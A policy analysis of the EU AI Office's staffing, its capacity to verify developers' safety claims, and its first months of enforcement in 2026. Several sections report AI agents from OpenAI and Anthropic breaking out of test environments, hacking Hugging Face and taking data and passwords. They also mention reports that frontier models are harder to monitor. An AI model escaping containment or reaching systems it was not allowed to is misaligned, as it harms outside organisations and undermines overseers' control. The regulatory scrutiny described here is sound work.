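Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Its technical staff alone outnumbered the entire staff of A3, the AI Office's safety unit. The institute started with £100 million in funding, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

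The AI Office and the British institute have different mandates, but this hardly justifies the Office having fewer testers. The institute has no equivalent law to enforce. Its researchers can choose which questions to study and depend on developers' cooperation, while the Office must prepare cases that would survive a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. Part of the Office's work is legal, and a larger research team would not do it, but the Office also needs technical evidence strong enough to defend in court.

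A reputation for good testing can also help a public body get access to models. Anthropic did not at first give the AI Office access to Mythos. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that the company might want only the best outside testers. He called the Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which has a proven record (quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Some of the Office's own officials thought it was understaffed and too low in the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

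Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a company's model, so access no longer depends on the company's opinion of the Office's testers. The Office still needs the technical expertise to test the model.

### What it takes to check one Model Report

When a company sends the AI Office a Model Report, staff first have to read all of it and check that it contains everything the Code requires. This takes several specialists, because someone who can judge a test on biological weapons may know little about cyber attacks.

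AI Office staff then have to check whether the evaluations support the company's conclusion. A low score may mean that the model could not do the task, that it refused, or that the testers gave up too soon. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, a company that allows one attempt per task will report a score of 5%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Staff therefore need to know how many attempts the company allowed, which tools the model had and how long it could work. A Model Report contains too few random samples for them to answer most of these questions.

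For the most important results, staff would want to rerun the test themselves or write a new one that the company has not seen. They need enough computing power, a version of the model with few safeguards and a secure place to work. Stan reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A regulator that runs tests carelessly could cause a similar incident.

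Finally, staff question the company, either informally or through a formal request for information, and assess its answers. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The AI Office normally examines a model after people have started using it. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) warns that regulators may learn of a new danger too late, because companies have to share full reports only at release. It recommends interim reports before deployment, which would give the Office more time but also more to read.

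### How much work the reports create

The table gives a rough estimate for one report. The staffing assumptions are illustrative, except for the 20 business days, which is the Code's suggested minimum for most evaluations.

| Step | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Five specialists for four days | 20 |
| Checking the evaluations | Five specialists for four days | 20 |
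| Rerunning two evaluations | Two people on each for 20 days | 80 |
| Questioning the company and writing an assessment | Four people for five days | 20 |
| Total | | 140 |

If ten developers have models with systemic risk, and each releases three a year that need a full report, there would be 30 reports a year. At 140 person-days each, they would take 4,200 person-days, or 21 full-time staff working 200 days a year. Twenty of the Code's six-monthly updates, at 30 person-days each, would take another three staff, for a total of 24. The ten developers could be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, though Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not signed the Code and would have to explain their compliance in some other form.

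A3 could just about manage this if nearly all its technical staff did nothing else, but they also have to review Frameworks, follow up incidents, help investigate companies and prepare revisions of the Code. If the Office reran evaluations for only one report in three, it would need about 16 people instead of 24. If developers released twice as many models, the full programme would need 45.

The estimate leaves out large investigations, and one serious case could occupy a team for months. This may partly explain why outsiders ask for many more staff. Touzet thinks supervising the strongest models will need more than 150 people, and the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, as Christoph reports. Voss wanted more than 200, including the compliance unit. On the estimate's assumptions, A3 has enough people to read every report carefully, but not to verify most of them.

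### The Scientific Panel, the adviser and outside evaluators

The Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict. Members serve two-year terms that began in early June 2026, about two months before the enforcement powers start, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

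The Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. They bring expertise that the Commission could not afford to hire full time, but they cannot replace permanent staff. If all 60 members gave the Office ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days of work, the equivalent of three employees.

The Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in September 2025, fifteen months after the Office opened. The Office therefore had no Lead Scientific Adviser for most of its first two years, including the entire period when the Code was drafted. Verdict reported Abate's appointment when enforcement began in August 2026.

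Contracted evaluators could do some of the testing, but developers need the same few qualified organisations for the Code's external evaluations. An organisation that tested a model for OpenAI could not credibly check its own work for the Commission later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can also help. It supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and Anthropic offered it access to Mythos.

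### Why the Office could not hire enough people

Pay is the most obvious problem. Recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with very low taxes, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to compete. The British institute also pays less than the companies, but it has been able to pay more than normal civil service salaries.

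The hiring rules also make recruitment harder. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, whereas the British institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. The Office also faces informal pressure to balance the nationalities of the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface thinks that more money would not fully solve the problem because European specialists are so scarce, and many of them prefer London or Paris to Brussels, or move to the United States.

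Even so, A3 has attracted some strong technical staff. Its first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Keeping such people is hard too. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined A3 in early 2025 and has since left.

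Pay and nationality do not fully explain the Office's staffing problems. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. He was already on Commission pay, so the Commission could presumably have appointed someone like him in 2024, though it may have spent the time looking for an outside specialist. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* pointed out the vacancy when the Office was just over 100 days old. In less than three months, by contrast, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

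The budget also reflects political priorities. During the Omnibus negotiations, members of Parliament asked for adequate money and enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, but accepted that this would depend on the normal budget procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final law contains the same condition, so it provided no new money by itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

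No public evidence links the AI Office's staff shortage to American pressure. Transformer, Voss and the Centre for Future Generations explain the shortage without mentioning such pressure. Dagens PS discusses Washington only as a risk to future enforcement, quoting Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who feared that the Trump administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The timing also counts against a link. The shortage began under Biden, and the Office grew by about 70% between December 2024 and August 2026, when Washington was pressing hardest. There is no evidence that fear of a dispute made the Commission less willing to fund enforcement, though it could have. American influence is clearer in the labour market, where US companies pay salaries that the Commission cannot match.

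### Checking what developers declare

In November 2026 the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

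Under the Code, the company calculates how much computing power it used, sets its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests, and judges whether a model is "similarly safe" to an older one and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Office can challenge each of these judgements, but only if it has information from a source other than the company.

Computing power is the easiest to check in principle. The Office can multiply the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips sustaining 400 trillion operations a second for 30 days would perform slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold. If the company declared only 25 days, the total would fall below the threshold. Staff could compare the company's figures with cloud invoices, electricity use and the logs of the training run. The comparison is harder when the developer owns the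 data centre, because most of those records then come from the developer. The check is mainly useful for borderline cases, since the largest models are so far over the threshold that small errors would not matter.

Evaluation results take more work to check. Staff have to rerun tests and also establish that the company tested the version it released and did not leave out tests with worse results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to the model would still not reveal some of the most important choices, such as what a company counts as safe or when it decides to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose. Its claim that nothing compels developers to disclose these decisions is too strong, since signatories must justify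 their risk tiers and explain why they accept the remaining risk. But each signatory does so in its own terms, and a common taxonomy would make it easier for a small unit to compare their explanations.

Some facts are visible only from inside a company, such as whether staff follow the security rules or ignored a warning before release. The Commission says it may interview employees during investigations, and it has opened a confidential whistleblower tool. A tip from an engineer could save A3 weeks of testing, although the Code's weaker promise against retaliation may discourage people from sending one.

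Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, where the teams could watch tests as they happen instead of reconstructing them from a report. Placing two people at each of ten developers would require twenty staff, more than half of the AI Office's unit A3.

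## The first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. By early December there was no public sign of a model evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine.

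### The appeal for early enforcement

In July 2026, researchers and civil society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the whole system would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed deserved penalties, Soares reports. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the appeal on record before the first decisions so that it would not read as criticism of them.

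Touzet also thought the AI Office should first concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps beginning with cyber risks, and should not wait for a major incident. She warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

The Commission planned a gentler start. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. In its published answers about enforcement, the Commission said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It called its informal compliance talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and said that the AI Office might use formal powers where these talks were not enough.

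### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent two sets of requests. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the first went to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office asked these developers how they secure their models, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. It also asked how they use outside experts to test the models and how they monitor the models after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

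The second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. Missing summaries are easy to spot, and a small staff can send much the same letter to 30 companies. These requests have little to do with frontier safety, because the duty to publish a summary applies to every general-purpose model, however weak.

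Virkkunen later told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Article 55 contains no such obligation. Independent evaluation is a commitment in the voluntary Code. Virkkunen may have been simplifying, but if the AI Office takes the same view in a case against Meta, it will be enforcing the Code against a company that rejected it.

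The AI Office probably sent the requests on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in their dealings with the Office, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

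### Whether the companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", whereas Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. The difference could matter because "simple" often has a technical meaning in EU law. According to Mondaq, if the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system it supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot, the company may ignore it and risks a fine only if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, an incomplete answer can also lead to a fine.

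The articles on general-purpose models do not distinguish between simple and binding requests. Article 91 provides for one kind of request, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores it or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Stan (2026) likewise notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request is enough for a fine. The August letters were therefore binding in effect, although they were called simple requests, and the normal cap on fines applies.

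It is not fully clear how the Commission would treat a company that does not reply to a request. The German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions with model developers too. If so, it would probably issue a decision before fining a company that had not replied, because the company could claim that the request's title had misled it.

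Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had answered the security requests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, another account of the Lisbon interview. Those companies now risk a fine over those requests only if their answers turn out to be wrong, incomplete or misleading. The Commission has not said how many of the other companies have supplied their training summaries.

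### The Hugging Face intrusion and the duty to report it

The AI Office soon had incidents to deal with. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. An agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own, used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. It then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. DN reports that data and passwords were stolen.

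Whether this was a "serious incident" depends on which text applies. The Act's definition covers serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Hacking a website doesn't fit this definition well, although data theft might count as harm to property, or as a breach of rights if the data was personal.

The Code is much clearer because it explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. An agent that breaks into another company's production systems and takes passwords has surely caused one. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it should have treated the intrusion as a serious incident.

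The Code's five-day deadline for reporting such a breach starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Counting from that date, the first report was due by 25 July.

OpenAI appears to have reported the incident. On 31 July, EU officials told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In November, Virkkunen said yes when asked whether the two companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires. But companies file these reports through a secure platform, and neither the text nor the date of OpenAI's report is public, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI met the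 deadline. Even if the report was late, OpenAI could challenge a fine, because the Commission's power to impose one began on 2 August, eight days after the report was due.

After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's five days to report the intrusions began when it discovered them, regardless of how long ago they had happened. This is a weakness in the rule, because a company that rarely checks its old test runs will have fewer incidents to report, and the ones it misses may go unnoticed for years.

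### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Some lawyers doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic had a duty to report the intrusions, which happened while the companies were running tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions.

A Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Italian site considers the official's interpretation broad and says it could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

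The wording supports the lawyers, because the exemption depends on what the company was doing and when, and does not mention consequences. The Commission has a reasonable argument from the law's purpose. Lawmakers presumably left real-world tests out of the exemption because such tests can harm outsiders, and an agent that gets into another company's systems can do the same, even if nobody planned it. Article 55 also requires developers to mitigate risks from developing a model, which would cover very little if everything before release were exempt.

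The answer may also depend on whether the models involved had been released. A company can hardly claim the exemption for a model it already sells, but it has a better case for an unreleased one. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the systemic-risk duties do not apply when a developer knows least about what its model can do. This would leave a large gap, because supervision of internal use under the Code is already light.

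Both companies reported their incidents anyway. This suggests that they did not want to rely on the exemption, although a careful company might report as a precaution and still claim the exemption in court.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, so it had sent them formal requests.

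These were probably the August requests, since the subjects are identical. "Investigating" is also too strong if it means a formal case, because almost four weeks later Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that it was "also possible" to open investigations.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies the first formal questions known to be specifically about the incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, about any effect on the EU, and about what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. DN reports that it also asked which models were responsible. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

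Asking about the EU has a legal purpose as well as a practical one. Hugging Face is American, and the Commission's interpretation of the testing exemption requires an effect on the EU market. If the companies confirm that an escaped model reached European systems, the Commission will have a much stronger case that the Act applies.

Because the request covers "all instances", a company that leaves one out has given incomplete information. The Commission may fine the company for that alone, whatever it decides about the incident itself.

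Virkkunen explained the new questions by saying that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. An incident the Commission learned of from the press may have been too minor to report, or the company may not have noticed it in time. Not reporting it could also have been a breach of the duty to report serious incidents, but no case on that point is known.

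Other developers had incidents too. When Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel on 9 October, she mentioned Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. There is no public record of the Commission asking Google DeepMind or Meta about incidents. Meta would have been an obvious company to ask, because the Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests.

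### What the AI Office had done by early December

The table lists what is publicly known about each of the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

| Power | Known use between August and early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | Two sets of requests on 24 August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Demand access to a model | None |
| Evaluate a model | None |
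| Order a safety fix, or restrict or recall a model | None |
| Open proceedings that could lead to a fine | None |
| Impose a fine | None |

In May 2026, before the Commission could demand access to models, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to a new one, while talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, the cybersecurity agency ENISA or another department would receive the access OpenAI was offering. Regnier promised that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" (IAPP). Since then, the Commission has either not needed access or arranged it without saying so.

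The Scientific Panel is also at an early stage. It contributed questions to the November requests, but at its meeting on 23 November it was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. Uuk reports that the think tanks that wrote to the European Council that month want the Commission to follow up the requests with every available step if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

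### American pressure in the same months

In July 2026, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and users. Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. When the AI Office's powers took effect soon afterwards, everyone involved already knew how he might react to a fine on OpenAI.

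The US government is not known to have made a comparable statement about enforcing the AI Act in these months, before or after the requests of 24 August. The White House may have thought that letters asking for information were not worth a dispute. The incidents had also alarmed people in the United States, and Virkkunen pointed out that several American states were investigating them too. Trump would have found it awkward to defend the companies against questions that American officials were also asking.

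Washington did resist a related French proposal for the G7 countries to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, citing Politico. An anonymous White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. This shows a reluctance to make new international commitments about testing, but it was not an objection to the AI Office's questions, which American companies were already answering.

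### Ordinary first steps or caution towards Washington

Most of the AI Office's conduct is typical of a new regulator. It sent its first requests in just over three weeks, in August, when much of Brussels is on holiday. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was likely to begin with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security, and it did. Four months is too short to complete the steps required before a fine, particularly with a small staff, and the first cases under the Digital Services Act were no faster.

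Other evidence could suggest that the Commission was being cautious. On 31 July an official said that it would see whether it needed to follow up the incidents "more formally". It sent the specific questions fourteen weeks later. The Office could also have started an evaluation without waiting for the answers, because Article 92 allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, and agents breaking into other companies' systems are a clear example of such a risk. The association DIGITAL SME complained in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face intrusion had been "silence".

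The November questions probably followed the US midterm elections by coincidence. The AI Office sent them three days after the vote, in which Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, but Virkkunen had already publicly confirmed the earlier requests in October. The Scientific Panel began contributing questions only after its meeting on 9 October, and four weeks is a plausible time for sixty independent experts and a small unit to agree on what to ask.

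The longer delay is harder to explain. Part of the reason is probably that officials were waiting for the companies' accounts, and they did ask in their August requests whether models could break out of their environments. The legal dispute over testing gave them another reason to prepare carefully, since losing the first case in court would damage every later one. Still, a regulator that wanted to follow Touzet's advice could have asked in August how many incidents there had been.

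The Commission's actions against American companies under other laws suggest that it is not generally afraid of Washington. It fined Google in July. On 2 December, the EU's ban on AI tools that create intimate images without consent began to apply, and the Commission sent requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). However, hardly any government would defend such tools in public, and a request for information places little burden on its recipient. The requests are therefore weak evidence that the Commission would also fine American companies.

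On balance, the ordinary explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the order of the steps and most of their timing, while the argument that the Commission was being cautious depends largely on one delay with several possible causes. No official or document has connected that delay to Trump's threats. The Commission has also not yet had to make a decision under the AI Act that would cost an American developer money, which is when fear of retaliation would matter most. It could face one soon if the answers to the November questions show that a company failed to report a serious incident after 2 August.

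## American and European causes compared across the cases

The AI Office took fourteen weeks to send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their escaped models. It may have taken that time out of caution towards Washington or for ordinary preparation, and no public document shows which. The cause is similarly unclear in most of the earlier cases, but asking the same five questions about each one reduces the uncertainty.

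### Five tests of influence

- Did the American demand come before the change? A later demand cannot have caused it. An earlier one may have, but may also have had no effect.
- Does the change match the demand? A match with an unusual, specific request is good evidence. A match with a general complaint about burden is poor evidence, because almost any cut would fit it.
- Would European demands alone have been enough? If so, the EU would probably have made the change without the Americans.
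- Did American firms gain more than European ones? This test is weak for the systemic-risk duties, because most of the developers they cover are American and nearly any cut helps those developers most.
- Is there testimony or a document on motive? An internal paper would count for more than a spokesman's denial, since officials rarely admit to giving way.

Even if European demands were enough to produce a change, American pressure may also have had an influence. If two groups of governments can each block a law and both do, neither group was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that neither had any influence. American pressure may also have made a change faster or larger.

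The table applies the tests to the main outcomes of each case, including those where the EU refused.

| Outcome | American demand came first | Match | European demands enough | American firms gained most | Evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing left out of the Act, 2023 | Yes | Close to Google's and Microsoft's requests | Unclear | Yes | None |
| AI Liability Directive withdrawn, 2025 | Yes, from business groups | Exact | Very likely | No | Commission denied American influence |
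| Discrimination no longer a compulsory risk in the Code, March 2025 | Yes, from Google and Microsoft | Exact | Unclear | Probably | None |
| SL3 security minimum removed from the Code, by July 2025 | Yes, from model providers | Close | Unclear | Yes | None |
| Code published despite the US letter, July 2025 | Yes | None, request refused | No concession to explain | No | Commission said it would not back down |
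| Lenient first year for signatories | Yes, from trade associations | Partial | Probably | No | Commission said some measures take time |
| High-risk rules delayed, 2026 | Yes | Partial, since Washington and Meta wanted more | Yes | No | An official said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington |
| Model duties and enforcement powers kept on schedule | Yes | None, request refused | European chief executives also failed | No | Commission ruled out a pause |
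| AI Office short of staff | None known | None | Pay and hiring rules explain most of it | Possibly | None |
| Incident questions sent after fourteen weeks, 2026 | None known on the AI Act | None | No European demand known | Yes | None |

No outcome passes all five tests. Company requests come closest, particularly on outside testing in 2023 and on the wording of the Code. The US government's requests fall further short. The closest match to an outcome is its August 2023 suggestion that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and on that point the negotiators went further than it had asked. Its two largest known requests, to stop the Code in its current form and reportedly to pause the whole Act, failed.

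### The security clause of the Code

In March 2025 the drafters required companies to protect their models at RAND's SL3 or an equivalent level. By July each company set its own security goal, within limits.

Model providers had asked for something similar early in the year. They wanted the Code to set security goals without prescribing methods, according to the joint paper that Google filed in Germany. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper with no named author, calls in more detail for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" security measures that distinguish between assets according to risk and rely on technical standards where feasible.

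The final July text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), matches each of these points. It lets companies define the goal themselves. Its detailed protections concentrate on model weights, whereas the March commitment also covered training methods, data and code. It also requires companies to explain in their Model Reports how far their security follows "relevant international standards" or other guidance. Three specific matches are less likely to be a coincidence than a shared general preference for flexibility would be. The match is incomplete, though, because the providers' first choice was to delete the protections for stored weights, and the drafters kept them.

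The timing complicates this account, because the providers' objections were on record by February, yet in March the drafters kept SL3 and described it as a minimum. Something must have changed their minds afterwards. Providers may have repeated the request in private workshops, or the Commission may have worried more about signatures as the deadline approached. The US letter also arrived in this period.

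Washington probably did not ask for this particular cut. The only AI danger Vance had discussed at length in Paris was authoritarian governments stealing or misusing the technology. The drafters removed SL4 and SL5, the levels designed to resist states, so the clause lost most of its force against that threat. A general American demand for a lighter Code could still have produced the cut as a side effect.

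Security does not seem to have been the companies' main concern either. An insider at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". A joint industry statement in May, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), objected to outside involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting, copyright measures and unclear effects on companies that build on models, but did not mention security.

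The experts could also have reached the new wording by themselves. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included the principle that the Code should recognise less burdensome methods if they achieve equal or better safety, which leads naturally to letting companies choose their defences. Another of its principles, that measures should be specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, favours keeping a named level. The principles therefore don't explain why the experts waited until after March to change the wording.

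European demand is the hardest part to judge. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft. Some European respondents may have criticized SL3, but the known European complaints were mostly about burden and scope.

Company lobbying probably contributed to the change, though whether it was purely American is less certain. Google filed the joint paper, but the companies that endorsed it are unnamed, and a European developer such as Mistral would have welcomed the same freedom.

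### Why one delay succeeded and the other failed

The high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models are a better comparison, because the EU treated them differently while facing the same American government. In the AI Omnibus, the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which affect companies across industries, many of them European. If American pressure had driven the Omnibus, the Commission would more likely have eased the duties for models first, since those fall mainly on American developers.

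One reason may be that the duties for models had already begun when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and suspending a rule is more awkward than postponing it. But the Commission's powers to enforce those duties would not begin for more than eight months, and the EU could have postponed that date in the Omnibus but did not.

By September, the Commission had ruled out a full pause but not a partial delay. Yvo Volman, a director in its digital department, told a parliamentary committee that a full pause was "not on the table", according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. When asked about a partial delay, he said only that the focus was on supporting companies. The French and German governments requested a partial delay two months later.

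Several governments with votes in the Council wanted lighter rules. In July 2025, just after Denmark took over the Council presidency, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said there were "no sacred cows" in the EU's digital laws, Euronews reported. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, names Poland and Denmark among the states that favoured deregulation.

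At the Berlin summit in November, the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, told journalists that uncertainties in the Act were "slowing our own ability to innovate". Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also supported the delay, according to Euronews. He preferred learning from mistakes to ruling out every risk beforehand. That is an argument for lighter rules in general, so he would probably have supported the delay even if the standards had been ready.

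Virkkunen gave the missing standards as her reason for the delay. A week before the proposal, she said the Commission was considering how to give companies legal certainty without them, according to Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025). Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), which reports on an interview with her the following June, instead attributes the delay to industry complaints that the rules could impede innovation.

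The best evidence for American influence is still the unnamed official's statement to the Financial Times that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the Act. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the Commission's reply that it would "always remain fully behind the AI Act and its objectives". On the same day its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states", according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). Asked about US pressure, he said the EU listened to concerns but it was not for a third country to decide. These replies do not contradict the official, because listening to concerns is compatible with "engaging".

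Washington's reaction suggests that it wanted other concessions more than the delay. EU representatives presented the wider package to their American counterparts on 24 November. *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dismissed it. He tied any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weaker versions of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, neither of which is an AI law.

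Lutnick's response makes a trade of high-risk rules for tariff relief unlikely. It does not prove that the Commission did not have the United States in mind, because a negotiator might belittle one concession to get another. ECFR also describes the Omnibus as slowing the obligations for general-purpose systems, but the enacted law delayed only the marking duty for existing generative systems and did not change the safety duties.

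European demands were therefore enough to delay the high-risk obligations, while American pressure was not enough to move the dates for the model obligations. The companies may also have cared less about those dates by then, because the final Code already included part of what they had asked for.

### Four competing explanations

The case that US government pressure was decisive rests on the size of the threat. Washington can hurt European exporters in areas unrelated to AI, and the Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules. Washington also reportedly considered sanctions on European officials who had helped to draft them. Officials facing such threats would take them into account without a new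 warning before every decision.

ECFR comes close to this position when it argues that Brussels tried to appease Washington with softer policies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, is blunter about the trade threats in *Innovation or irrelevance*: "So far, this pressure is working." The academic paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the more modest claim that American deregulatory advocacy has influenced the EU's priorities in implementing the Act. This advocacy could come from companies as well as the government.

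The best objection to crediting American pressure is that the results do not follow Washington's priorities. The EU published the Code, began applying the duties and kept the start date for fines. It did retreat on high-risk systems and liability, but strong European groups wanted that too. Even ECFR traces the Omnibus to the Draghi report and growing pressure from European business.

Company lobbying is better supported as an explanation for individual clauses. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculate that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. They also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the current Parliament, up from one in the previous term, and found that the Omnibus was a priority in these meetings. SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025 the largest technology companies met senior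 Commission staff more than once per working day on average.

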